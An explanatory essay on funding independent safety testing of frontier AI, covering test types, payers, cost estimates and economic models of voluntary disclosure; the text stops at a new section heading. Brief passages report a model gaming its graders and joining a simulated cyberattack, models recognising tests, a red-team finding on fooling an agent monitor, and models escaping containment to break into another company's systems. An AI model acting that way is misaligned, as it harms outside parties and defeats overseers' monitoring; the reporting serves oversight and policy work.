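# Who pays for independent safety testing of AI systems when developers can test privately

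## What independent testing is and who can pay for it

Independent safety testing of AI means that people outside a developer's control examine its AI system to find out whether it could cause serious harm. Most of the debate concerns large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and test them internally. They also let outsiders test them to some degree, mostly by choice and on terms the companies largely set. Outside testers need salaries, computing power and access to the models, and nobody has settled who should provide them.

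### What a test examines

In the simplest case, a tester gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures a property of a system or of the organisation behind it, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. People ordinarily call both of these tests, and each can examine quite different things.

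A capability test measures what an AI system could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. In November 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a Californian nonprofit) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that examined the risk that the model might automate AI research, or copy itself and keep running outside human control. METR estimated that the model could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones.

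Behaviour tests measure what a system tends to do, for instance whether it lies or takes actions nobody assigned to it. Two such tests of the same model can give very different results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that pursued high scores from its graders. The model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated cyberattack on another company, yet Anthropic's automated evaluations had not detected severe misalignment in it.

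Testers check a model's safeguards by trying to break them. For example, if a model refuses to discuss a dangerous compound under its usual name, a tester with a chemistry background might ask again in an alternative notation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites this as a reason these testers need specialist knowledge as well as skill at tricking models.

The newest kind of independent testing examines companies' own practices. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one software setting caused the monitoring system to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that traffic. Questioning the model from outside would not have exposed this flaw, and Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought it very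 hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

None of these tests gives a guarantee, so whoever pays for one gets only partial evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system could behave worse than the worst behaviour a tester finds. Researchers who spoke to NPR doubted how far test results carry over to the real world, and some worried that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response.

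### Who runs it

Private tests happen before independent ones and are probably more common. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an internal team checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the team adds protections and then assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers also bring in outside specialists to design evaluations for internal use. These tests are private too, because the developer can keep the results, and even the tests' existence, to itself.

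In a commissioned outside test, the developer invites an external organisation to examine the model under contract, with or without a fee, and some account of the findings usually becomes public. The contract's terms can limit the test. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then got only four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testers have adopted, a test often needs 20 business days or more, according to NPR.

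Government institutes run tests as well, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have found problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. Public bodies can also use classified material, for example on engineered pathogens, that private testers can rarely access. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, cite this as one of the main reasons to give governments the most sensitive work.

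An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to internal systems, documents and staff as an employee. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first case. The leading laboratories have since promised longer arrangements, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled system of funding.

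*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which the evaluators use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. Being outside the company is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. The paper adds two practical conditions, which are that the evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and to continue their work over time.

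### Four decisions that tend to get merged

Arguments about who should pay for testing often involve three other questions: who picks the tester, who sees the result, and who may publish it. Developers currently have most of the say on all four. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what is made public. Having someone else pay would not necessarily reduce developers' control over the rest.

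METR's work with OpenAI suggests that a developer can keep some control over testing even when it doesn't pay the tester. METR accepts free computing power and access to models from AI companies but takes no other payment from them, so it is about as financially independent of developers as a tester currently gets. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used its own suite of software tasks, but it depended on OpenAI for access, including to a version of the model without its usual restrictions and to the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the account before publication. METR attributes this requirement to the sensitive information it had received, and nothing in its note indicates that OpenAI suppressed a finding, although OpenAI had the power to do so.

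A regulator can also choose the tester while the company being tested pays. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can order a review of a financial firm by an outside "skilled person" and can appoint the reviewer itself. The firm still pays, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

A regulator might also receive the full findings while the public gets only a one-page statement. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure options for embedded evaluators, from complete silence, through a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary or a detailed report. They recommend the detailed report, with editorial control for the tester and a narrow right for the developer to redact sensitive material. They add that some contracts could let a developer withdraw before anything is published, in which case the right to publish would have little effect.

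An evaluator's independence also depends on the form its support takes. When Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa, they treated a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the funded period, but counted computing credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. In their sample, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them never reached more than partial independence. A tester that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR has disclosed that its free access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

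### The possible payers

Testing organisations today live mostly on philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list several alternatives and decline to recommend one, since there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The main candidates are these:

- The developer can pay its tester directly, as Anthropic does with the consulting firm Accenture, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company itself thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.
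- A group of developers can pay into a common fund, from which a third party chooses and pays the testers.
- A public body can test with its own staff, or give contracts and grants to others, at taxpayers' expense.
- Philanthropic foundations and donors can support nonprofit testers, for as long as they stay interested.
- An insurer can pay because it needs an accurate picture of the risk it covers, although some insurers currently exclude AI-related harm altogether and so have little reason to.

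### Why the bill is disputed

For most services, the person who benefits pays. Safety testing fits that rule badly, partly because a test result is useful to many people at once. A hospital choosing a model, a government department, an investor and a rival developer with a similar design can all use the same finding without using it up. Brundage and colleagues count this among the main attractions of outside testing, because customers can rely on one shared assessment instead of each repeating it.

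Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. Public goods are hard to sell. If a test costs $2 million and 100 organisations would each gain $50,000 from knowing the result, their combined gain is $5 million, so the test is worth running. But no single organisation would spend $2 million to gain $50,000, and each does best if the others pay and it reads the report for free.

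However, a test result becomes a public good only when it is published. A result kept under a nondisclosure agreement benefits the people inside the agreement, so taxpayers have much less reason to fund a report that a company's lawyers can hold back. Some findings should stay confidential in any case, because they would help people misuse the system or make future tests easier to game.

Much of the harm that testing can prevent also falls on people who neither made the system nor bought it. In July 2026 models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their closed environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face was involved because the models could reach its computers, not because it was a customer. OpenAI suffered as well, and Charnock and colleagues quote its statement that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".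 A developer therefore has some reason to pay for prevention, but less than society as a whole does.

In a hypothetical case, the same $2 million test lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and an accident would cost the developer $50 million and outsiders $450 million. The expected savings from the test are then $0.5 million for the developer and $5 million for the developer and outsiders together. A developer that counts only its own losses will turn down the test, even though it is worth two and a half times its price. Liability law narrows the gap to the extent that victims can recover their losses, but a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company could pay for.

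Third-party harm explains why a purely voluntary market will produce too little testing, but it does not by itself determine who should pay for the rest. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that developers should pay, since they introduce the risk and profit from it. Thurnherr and colleagues also see a case for putting most of the cost on AI companies, but warn that paying should not give the companies a right to run the tests. In the example above, the test would get done whether a law compelled the developer to spend the $2 million or the public provided a subsidy of a little over $1.5 million. The choice between the law and the subsidy depends on what is fair and who can be relied on to keep paying.

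Developers are harder to charge for outside tests because they mostly do not need them for their own purposes. The Frontier Model Forum describes external assessments as a complement to internal ones, never a replacement, on the grounds that internal teams know their systems best. This view comes from the developers themselves and probably overrates their teams a little, since METR found weaknesses at Anthropic that the company had not known about. Still, a developer that wants an outside view can hire testers privately and keep the results to itself, though it cannot privately produce a finding that sceptical outsiders will believe.

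To gain that credibility, a developer takes on risks as well as paying a fee. An outside tester may learn trade secrets or publish something embarrassing, and its records may end up in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Charnock and colleagues worry that as long as embedded assessments stay voluntary, only the developers who agree to them will take on these risks.

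A developer can decline an outside test and rely on private ones. Economists call this alternative to a deal the developer's outside option, and it limits what a tester can charge. Suppose a private test gives a developer information worth $10 million, and an outside test would add only customers' trust, worth $1 million. The developer will run the private test either way, so it will pay at most $1 million for the outside one, minus whatever it expects to lose from a bad finding. If the tester's costs are higher than that, the developer will decline and release the model based on its private results, unless the law requires the outside test or someone else pays for it.

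## Estimating what the tests cost

An outside test costs a developer more than the tester's fee. The tester can invoice for its salaries, computing power and secure access to the model, but not for the developer's own staff time, any delay to the release, or the risk that secrets leak. Published estimates mostly leave out these last three costs, so a scheme that relies on those estimates will probably understate what taking part costs a developer.

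### What goes into the bill

Salaries are probably the largest cost of a short test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a study in which METR assumed that skilled AI research work costs $150 an hour. At that rate, five people working full time for ten weeks would cost $300,000 before overheads.

Computing for standard tests costs less than this, but the cost of repeated runs adds up. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine models once through each of nine sets of tasks. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result needs repeated runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running the full set eight times at about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model.

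Long research tasks cost more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports an average cost per task of $3.90 for the cheapest model it examined and $89.90 for the most expensive, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Running a hundred such tasks eight times each would cost about $3,000 on the cheapest model and $72,000 on Opus 4.7. These figures are based on public prices. The developer presumably spends less than that to supply the computing, so free credits cost it less than their face value.

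Testers with deep access to a model also need a secure place to use it. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, supervised work on the developer's premises, or a closed computing environment that protects the developer's secrets and stops the developer from watching the tests. Testers have to provide some of this security themselves. Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) planned a £19.5 million scheme to buy outside AI research and evaluations. Its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) told suppliers that they would hold officially sensitive material and have to meet security requirements.

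The developer's staff have to set up access, find documents, sit for interviews, answer follow-up questions and check the draft report for factual errors. Nobody seems to have published how many hours this takes.

How long a test delays a release depends mostly on when the test happens. A test that runs alongside the developer's internal ones may cause no delay, while one that starts when the model is otherwise ready delays the release by the test's full length. Developers often test, fix and test again, NPR reports, so there can be several rounds. Strictly, only the wait for the tester counts as delay from testing. If a test uncovers a dangerous flaw, the weeks of repair are excluded because the flaw made them necessary.

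Developers act as if this time is expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. Some evaluators want to test during training instead, mainly because they argue a model can do harm before release. Earlier testing could also shorten the wait before release.

The risk of a leak grows as testers get deeper access. It may also grow when rival developers share a tester, because the tester's staff could carry one company's methods to another.

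### Which costs recur

Test methods are largely a fixed cost, and many developers can share them. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (August 2024) offered an estimated £950,000 for a year's work on chemistry and biology tests for the UK's AI Safety Institute. Once such tests exist, the institute can run them on any developer's model. Secure facilities are also largely a fixed cost, but they are harder to share. A developer that has built a closed testing environment can reuse it for later models and let other testers use it, but its rivals may not want to put their models there.

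Each new model requires most of the tester's hours again, along with more computing and developer staff time, and brings another delay and another risk of leaks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version the tester examined, and that an updated model needs a fresh assessment. But Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, so a developer with six releases in a year should not pay for six governance reviews.

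The fixed cost of building a test also recurs when the test stops being useful. Many leading models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer measure much. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require buying serious, unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A flaw loses its value for this purpose once someone publishes it, so the tester would have to keep buying new ones.

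### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues attach rough prices to four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the tester does | What the tester can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months, with some internal information | Intentional concealment, undisclosed systems, capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 per engagement |
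| 2: moderate | Spends months on one or more systems and on company practices, repeats some internal tests, interviews staff | Sophisticated fraud, problems in areas outside the sample | $1 million or more per engagement |
| 3: high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
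| 4: very high | Verifies continuously, inspects hardware and sites, and assumes the company may try to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the tester takes the company's statements largely on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the tester relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It says that from level 3 upwards, someone other than the company being tested must fund the work.

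The authors offer these prices as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", so they are best read as orders of magnitude. The level 1 range is at least plausible, since it would buy 2,000 to 4,000 hours of work at METR's $150 an hour. The figure for levels 3 and 4 is much less reliable, because in January 2026 the authors considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, so they were pricing services that nobody could yet buy. They expect prices to fall as testing is automated and start-up costs are spread out, but testers may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

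The prices also use different units, since level 1 is priced per engagement on one system and level 3 per year of watching a whole company. A developer with many releases could therefore spend about as much on separate level 1 tests as on a level 3 audit, if level 3 became available at the estimated price.

### A worked annual bill

A hypothetical developer has $500 million in annual revenue, releases six models a year and buys a level 1 engagement for each. The fee range and hourly rate below come from published sources, although METR's hourly rate was an assumption. Everything else is invented for illustration.

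| Item | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's fees | Six engagements at $300,000–$600,000, covering the tester's salaries, computing and security | $1.8–3.6 million |
| Developer's staff time | 500 hours per engagement at $150 an hour | $0.45 million |
| Delay | One week per model; each new model adds 10% to revenue; half of that revenue goes on serving customers | $2.9 million |
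| Leaks | A 1-in-1,000 chance per engagement of a $100 million loss | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $5.7–7.5 million |

Fees alone are 0.36% to 0.72% of revenue, and the full cost of testing is 1.1% to 1.5%. The estimate for the cost of delay starts from weekly revenue of about $9.6 million. A new model adds 10%, or $0.96 million a week, and the developer keeps half of that increase, so each week of delay costs it about $0.48 million. Delaying six models by a week each costs $2.9 million.

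This is the least reliable number in the table. It falls to zero if the tests run in parallel with internal work and don't delay release. If each test delays release by three weeks, it rises to about $8.7 million, more than everything else combined. The calculation also assumes that customers wait, and a developer that permanently lost them to a faster rival would lose far more. On the table's other assumptions, a week's delay costs more than the lowest level 1 fee if a new model adds more than about 6% to revenue, and more than the highest level 1 fee if it adds more than about 12%.

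Whether fees or delays matter more depends on the developer's size. A company with $50 million in revenue and the same six releases would spend 3.6% to 7.2% of that revenue on fees, so help with the fees could make a real difference. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fees are trivial, but delaying one model by a week would cost about $9.6 million on the same assumptions. That company would gain much more from a tester who can start early and finish on time than from a discount.

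### How an estimate goes wrong

The cost of testing includes delay as well as the fee. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the price of a high-quality set of pre-release tests at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and concluded that testing was too cheap to slow innovation. The comparison is good evidence that developers can afford the fee, but whether testing slows them down depends on how many weeks it takes, which the estimate omits. In the worked example, six tests at Wilson's price would cost $1.4 million, while staff time, delay and leaks would cost $3.9 million.

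Multiplying a fixed cost by the number of developers overstates the total. Suppose a biology test suite costs $1 million to build and $100,000 to run on each model, and ten developers release six models each. Building the suite once and running it 60 times costs $7 million. An analyst who assumes each developer needs its own suite gets $16 million. One who multiplies the $1.1 million cost of testing the first model by 60 gets $66 million.

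The $16 million figure would be right if the developers refused to share. The same kind of waste already happens on a smaller scale. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying for overlapping runs of the same tests, because almost nobody publishes results in enough detail for others to reuse them.

Published prices also cover very different things. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* cost about £63,500 in 2025, but it covered the institute's methods and did not involve testing an AI model. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports a €9.08 million European tender for help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The tender notice, European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists risk models and private test tools, which are mostly fixed costs, and on-demand attempts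 to break models' safeguards, which are recurring costs, so dividing the €9.08 million by the number of models would not give the price of a test.

The cost of running the same test can vary greatly between models. In April 2025, one set of hard tasks for AI assistants cost an estimated $1,265 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

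Some estimates start from what companies can afford. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They note that this is close to what large listed companies pay their financial auditors. Even the low end is nearly three times the highest fee total in the worked example. The extra money could pay for deeper tests, shared methods and secure facilities, but a fund cannot work out how much testing it needs to buy from a percentage of capital spending.

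## Predicting which developers will submit to an outside test

A developer usually knows from private tests roughly how safe its system is, but customers have little reason to take its word. The developer can prove what it knows by paying for a certificate, which is a tester's finding that outsiders can check and the developer cannot forge. Economists began to study sellers in this position around 1980 and first concluded that almost all of them would disclose what they knew without any law or subsidy.

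### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can publish its score for free. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, customers assume each system scores the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 are underrated, so they publish. The other three now average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

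*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a general version, using what Milgrom describes as essentially Sanford Grossman's argument. A salesman can reveal or conceal each of several facts about a product, but cannot lie. Because he could always reveal everything, he conceals a fact only if the buyer's estimate ends up at least as high as it would with full disclosure. But a buyer whose estimates are right on average can overrate some products only by underrating others, and a salesman whose product would be underrated would reveal everything instead. Concealment therefore gains nothing, and the buyer treats any gap in the report with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

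The argument needs four main premises:

- Customers can verify a published result.
- Publishing it costs nothing.
- Everyone knows that the developer has a result.
- Customers care about the score, and read silence correctly.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists more conditions, including that quality has a single dimension and that competing sellers do not react to each other's disclosures. AI developers meet few of these conditions.

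### When a premise fails

If customers cannot verify results, a developer with a score of 10 can claim 90, so nobody learns from the claim. A careless certifier can make things worse. Dranove and Jin cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy without much checking. The sites it certified were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites.

Customers may also not know whether a result exists. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few real buyers can do. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye dropped that assumption and showed that a seller with a bad result can then pass for one with no result.

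Even slight doubt about whether a developer has a result to publish can let a large share of developers hide low scores. Suppose scores lie evenly between 0 and 100, publishing is free, and a share q of developers has no result. Developers with results publish if they score above some cut-off t. The silent group contains developers without results, who average 50, and developers hiding scores below t, who average t/2. A developer scoring exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t must equal the silent group's average, which gives t = 100√q / (1 + √q). If a quarter of developers have no result, the cut-off is 33, so a third of those with results hide them. If only 1% have no result, 9% of those with results still hide them.

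The leading AI developers say publicly that they test their models, so customers have little doubt that some results exist. Customers are much less sure whether a developer ran a particular test for a particular danger. Rules that make developers reveal their private tests would reduce that uncertainty.

A developer might also skip the private test, and customers' expectations about this can be self-fulfilling. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller who initially knows no more than the buyers and can pay for a test. Buyers cannot distinguish a seller who never tested from one who tested and hid the result. Suppose a system is worth $100 million if safe and nothing if unsafe, with equal odds, and a test costs $30 million. If customers expect developers to test, they value a silent developer's system at nothing. Testing then brings in $50 million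 on average, or $20 million after the cost, so the developer tests. If customers expect no testing, they pay $50 million for a silent developer's system. Testing would then bring in $75 million on average, because the developer could publish a good result and hide a bad one, but that leaves only $45 million after the cost, so the developer doesn't test. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on customers' expectations rather than on the system or the test.

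### The cut-off score

Disclosure costs bear most directly on who pays for testing. In the following model, each developer knows its safety score s from private tests, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each point of safety is worth $1 million to society. Customers pay for a share b of that value, or b million dollars for each point they expect a system to have. A certificate reveals the exact score and costs the developer F million dollars in total.

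Suppose every developer above a cut-off t submits to the outside test. The silent developers then have scores between 0 and t, so customers assume an average of t/2 and pay b × t/2. A developer that submits earns bs − F. At the cut-off the two amounts are equal:

bt − F = bt/2, so t = 2F/b.

Only developers with scores above 2F/b submit. Participation, the share of developers that submit, is 1 − F/(50b). If F is more than 50b, nobody submits, because even a developer with a perfect score would gain too little from proving it.

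With F = 10 and b = 1, the cut-off is 20 and 80% of developers submit. The process resembles unravelling, but it stops before every developer submits. When everyone is silent, customers assume a score of 50, so developers above 60 gain enough from submitting to justify the $10 million fee. The average score of the silent developers then falls to 30, which leads those above 40 to submit, then those above 30, then those above 25. The cut-off keeps falling towards 20 but never passes it. At a cut-off of 20, the silent developers average 10, so a developer with a score of 15 would gain only $5 million by submitting, which is less than the fee.

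With b = 0.25, the cut-off is 80 and only 20% of developers submit. The test's cost and accuracy are unchanged, but each point a developer can prove now earns a quarter as much money.

| Total cost F | Participation if b = 1 | Participation if b = 0.5 | Participation if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| $5 million | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| $10 million | 80% | 60% | 20% |
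| $20 million | 60% | 20% | 0% |

F includes everything the developer gives up, including delay and the risk of leaks as well as the tester's fee. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue in the earlier example, a week's delay costs about $9.6 million and the cheapest kind of audit costs under $1 million, so F is roughly 10. A second week of delay would raise F to about 20. Participation would then fall from 80% to 60% if b = 1, and would fall to zero if b = 0.25. Waiving the tester's fee would raise participation by about a percentage point if b = 1.

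Small developers earn less from each point because they sell less. For the $10 billion developer, b = 1 means that going from the worst score to the best would add 1% to revenue. At the same 1%, a developer with $500 million in revenue would earn only $50,000 a point. Its total cost per test in the worked example was about $1 million, so its cut-off would be 40 instead of 20. Other things equal, small developers should skip outside tests more often.

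There is some evidence that costs and rewards affect disclosure as the formula implies. Dranove and Jin report that eBay sellers posted more photographs after switching to software that made posting them easier, and that companies in industries that depend more on outside finance disclosed more financial information.

### Which systems stay out

The developers below the cut-off have the least safe systems, which are the ones a regulator would most want tested. If b = 1, the fifth of developers who stay silent have an average score of 10, so customers at least know that something is wrong with their systems. If b = 0.25, four-fifths of developers stay silent, and their average score is 40, not far below the overall average of 50. Outsiders then can't tell a silent developer whose system scores 79 from one whose system scores 1.

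Third-party harm lowers b, because customers pay for their own safety, not other people's. If customers bear only a tenth of the harm a system might cause, b will be around 0.1. No developer would then submit unless the total cost were below $5 million.

b also differs between dangers. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Voluntary testing should therefore be most common for the dangers that fall on paying customers, and rarest for catastrophic misuse.

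Some developers that submit would prefer that certificates did not exist. With F = 10 and b = 1, as before, every developer earns $50 million if there are no certificates. Once there are, a developer with a score of 50 earns $40 million after paying the $10 million cost, which is less than before but more than the $10 million it would earn by staying silent. Certificates leave every developer with a score below 60 worse off, including the 40% of developers between 20 and 60 who pay for one. If b = 0.25, every developer below 90 is worse off. A majority of developers could therefore oppose a certification scheme that most of them would join once it existed.

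This is close to the reasoning in *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982), which concluded that free markets produce too much disclosure and that governments should subsidise sales without it. In the score model, customers pay an average of $50 million per system with or without certificates, so certificates only move money from less safe developers to safer ones, and the cost of testing is wasted. But the calculation ignores third parties. They benefit if testing leads developers to fix dangerous systems, and that benefit appears in nobody's revenue. Jovanovic also cautioned that the results seem to depend on the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality.

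Repeated releases give even safe developers a reason to hesitate. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a seller with a good result stays silent because disclosing it would make silence look worse later, when its results might be poorer. A developer that expects its next model to be more dangerous could hesitate for the same reason. F should also include this expected loss, even though the tester doesn't charge for it.

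### A handful of rivals

The formula describes a large population, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of submitting, the chance that all five submit is 33%. With b = 0.25, the chance that none submits is also 33%. A voluntary scheme could therefore cover the whole industry or none of it, largely by luck.

The formula also ignores how rivals respond to each other. If certificates show that two sellers' products are equally good, the sellers can compete only on price. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which two competitors may choose not to disclose quality for this reason, even when disclosure is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that a firm with a high-quality product may also withhold this information when products have several attributes and customers want different things.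 AI models fit that description, since customers choose them for speed, price and coding ability as well as safety.

Only about half of US health maintenance organisations (HMOs), a type of health insurer, disclosed their quality through the body that assessed them. Cost cannot be the main reason the others didn't, because some of them had already submitted their data and told the assessor not to publish the results by name. HMOs in more competitive markets disclosed earlier, but the disclosure rate was lower there. The HMOs that disclosed were better on average, as the cut-off model predicts, though the two groups overlapped in quality.

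Competitors may even prefer an inaccurate test. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) describes laboratory markets in which two sellers could buy certificates. Sellers made more profit with noisy certificates than with accurate ones. The difference was modest when product quality ranged from 50 to 100 but sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100, because random errors made similar products look different. The leading AI developers may resemble the sellers in the narrower range if their models are about equally safe.

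An entire industry can also have a reason to keep quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. None of them wanted to disclose long-term harms, even if its own brand was less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. AI developers could have the same reason not to disclose a danger that all their models share.

### Noisy tests

Making a test less reliable can lead more developers to submit to it. Suppose the tester reports one result in five as inconclusive, at random, and customers assume that a system with an inconclusive result is as safe as the average system submitted. With F = 10 and b = 1, even a developer with a score of 0 has a one-in-five chance of earning $50 million. That is worth $10 million on average, which just covers the cost, so participation rises from 80% to 100%. With b = 0.25, it rises only from 20% to 25%.

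Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) derive a more general result in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*. In their model, a firm knows its own value and can pay to disclose it, but investors see the disclosure with random error. The error makes the worst disclosing firm look better than it is, because investors partly confuse it with the firms above it. If the cost is low enough, every firm discloses, which never happens when investors see disclosures accurately and disclosure has a positive cost.

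At higher costs, the same conditions can produce two cut-offs. At the high cut-off, few firms disclose, and raising the cost discourages more of them, as in the simple formula. At the low one, almost every firm discloses, investors take silence as a very bad sign, and raising the cost leads more firms to disclose. Two cut-offs can also occur when scores have a fixed minimum and maximum, as they do here, though nobody discloses once the cost is high enough.

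This result is purely theoretical and assumes that firms care only about the average outcome. A developer that fears a false alarm more than it values a lucky pass would avoid noisy tests. Still, the result means that high participation is weak evidence that a scheme works. In the score model, a test that measured nothing could attract every developer, provided the total cost stayed below 50b.

### How people read silence

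Unravelling depends on customers treating silence as bad news, and experiments suggest that they only partly do so. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds of a game. In each round, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, which the sender could report truthfully or withhold. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

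Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but reported only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. If unravelling had worked perfectly, they would have reported every number from 2 upwards, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they heard nothing. Hiding a 2 was the right choice, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when they heard nothing. The receivers knew that senders hid their 1s, but they underestimated how often senders revealed 2s and 3s, so they overestimated the hidden numbers.

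When players learned the true number after every round, the receivers' errors almost disappeared in the last 15 rounds. Letting players take turns in both roles had little effect by itself, and showing them overall statistics on what senders had disclosed did not improve their guesses. Receivers also did no better in a final task where they could earn ten times as much.

A version with numbers from 1 to 10, which 84 people played without feedback, gives a rough measure of the error. The numbers that senders hid averaged 2.6, and receivers guessed 3.4 on average. Someone who ignored the silence would guess 5.5, the average of all ten numbers, so receivers' guesses were about 28% of the way from the correct answer to that guess.

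If AI customers made the same mistake, they would value a silent developer at 28% of 50 plus 72% of t/2. With F = 10 and b = 1, the cut-off would rise from 20 to 37.5 and participation would fall from 80% to about 62%. With b = 0.25, participation would fall from 20% to about 16%. The second drop is smaller because most developers were already silent, so silence was never a very bad sign.

Evidence from real markets is consistent with the laboratory results. Many American makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off their labels until a law required it. When they had to disclose it, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings. Jin and colleagues also cite research finding that film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release and that audiences do not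 fully allow for this.

Professional buyers at governments and large companies probably do better than students and shoppers, and they can ask a developer why it has no certificate. But professionals also need feedback to learn, and AI safety provides little. Serious accidents are rare, and some hurt people other than the customer. A company that buys from a developer with no certificate will usually see nothing go wrong, whatever the system's true score.

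## Setting the fee when a developer can test in-house instead

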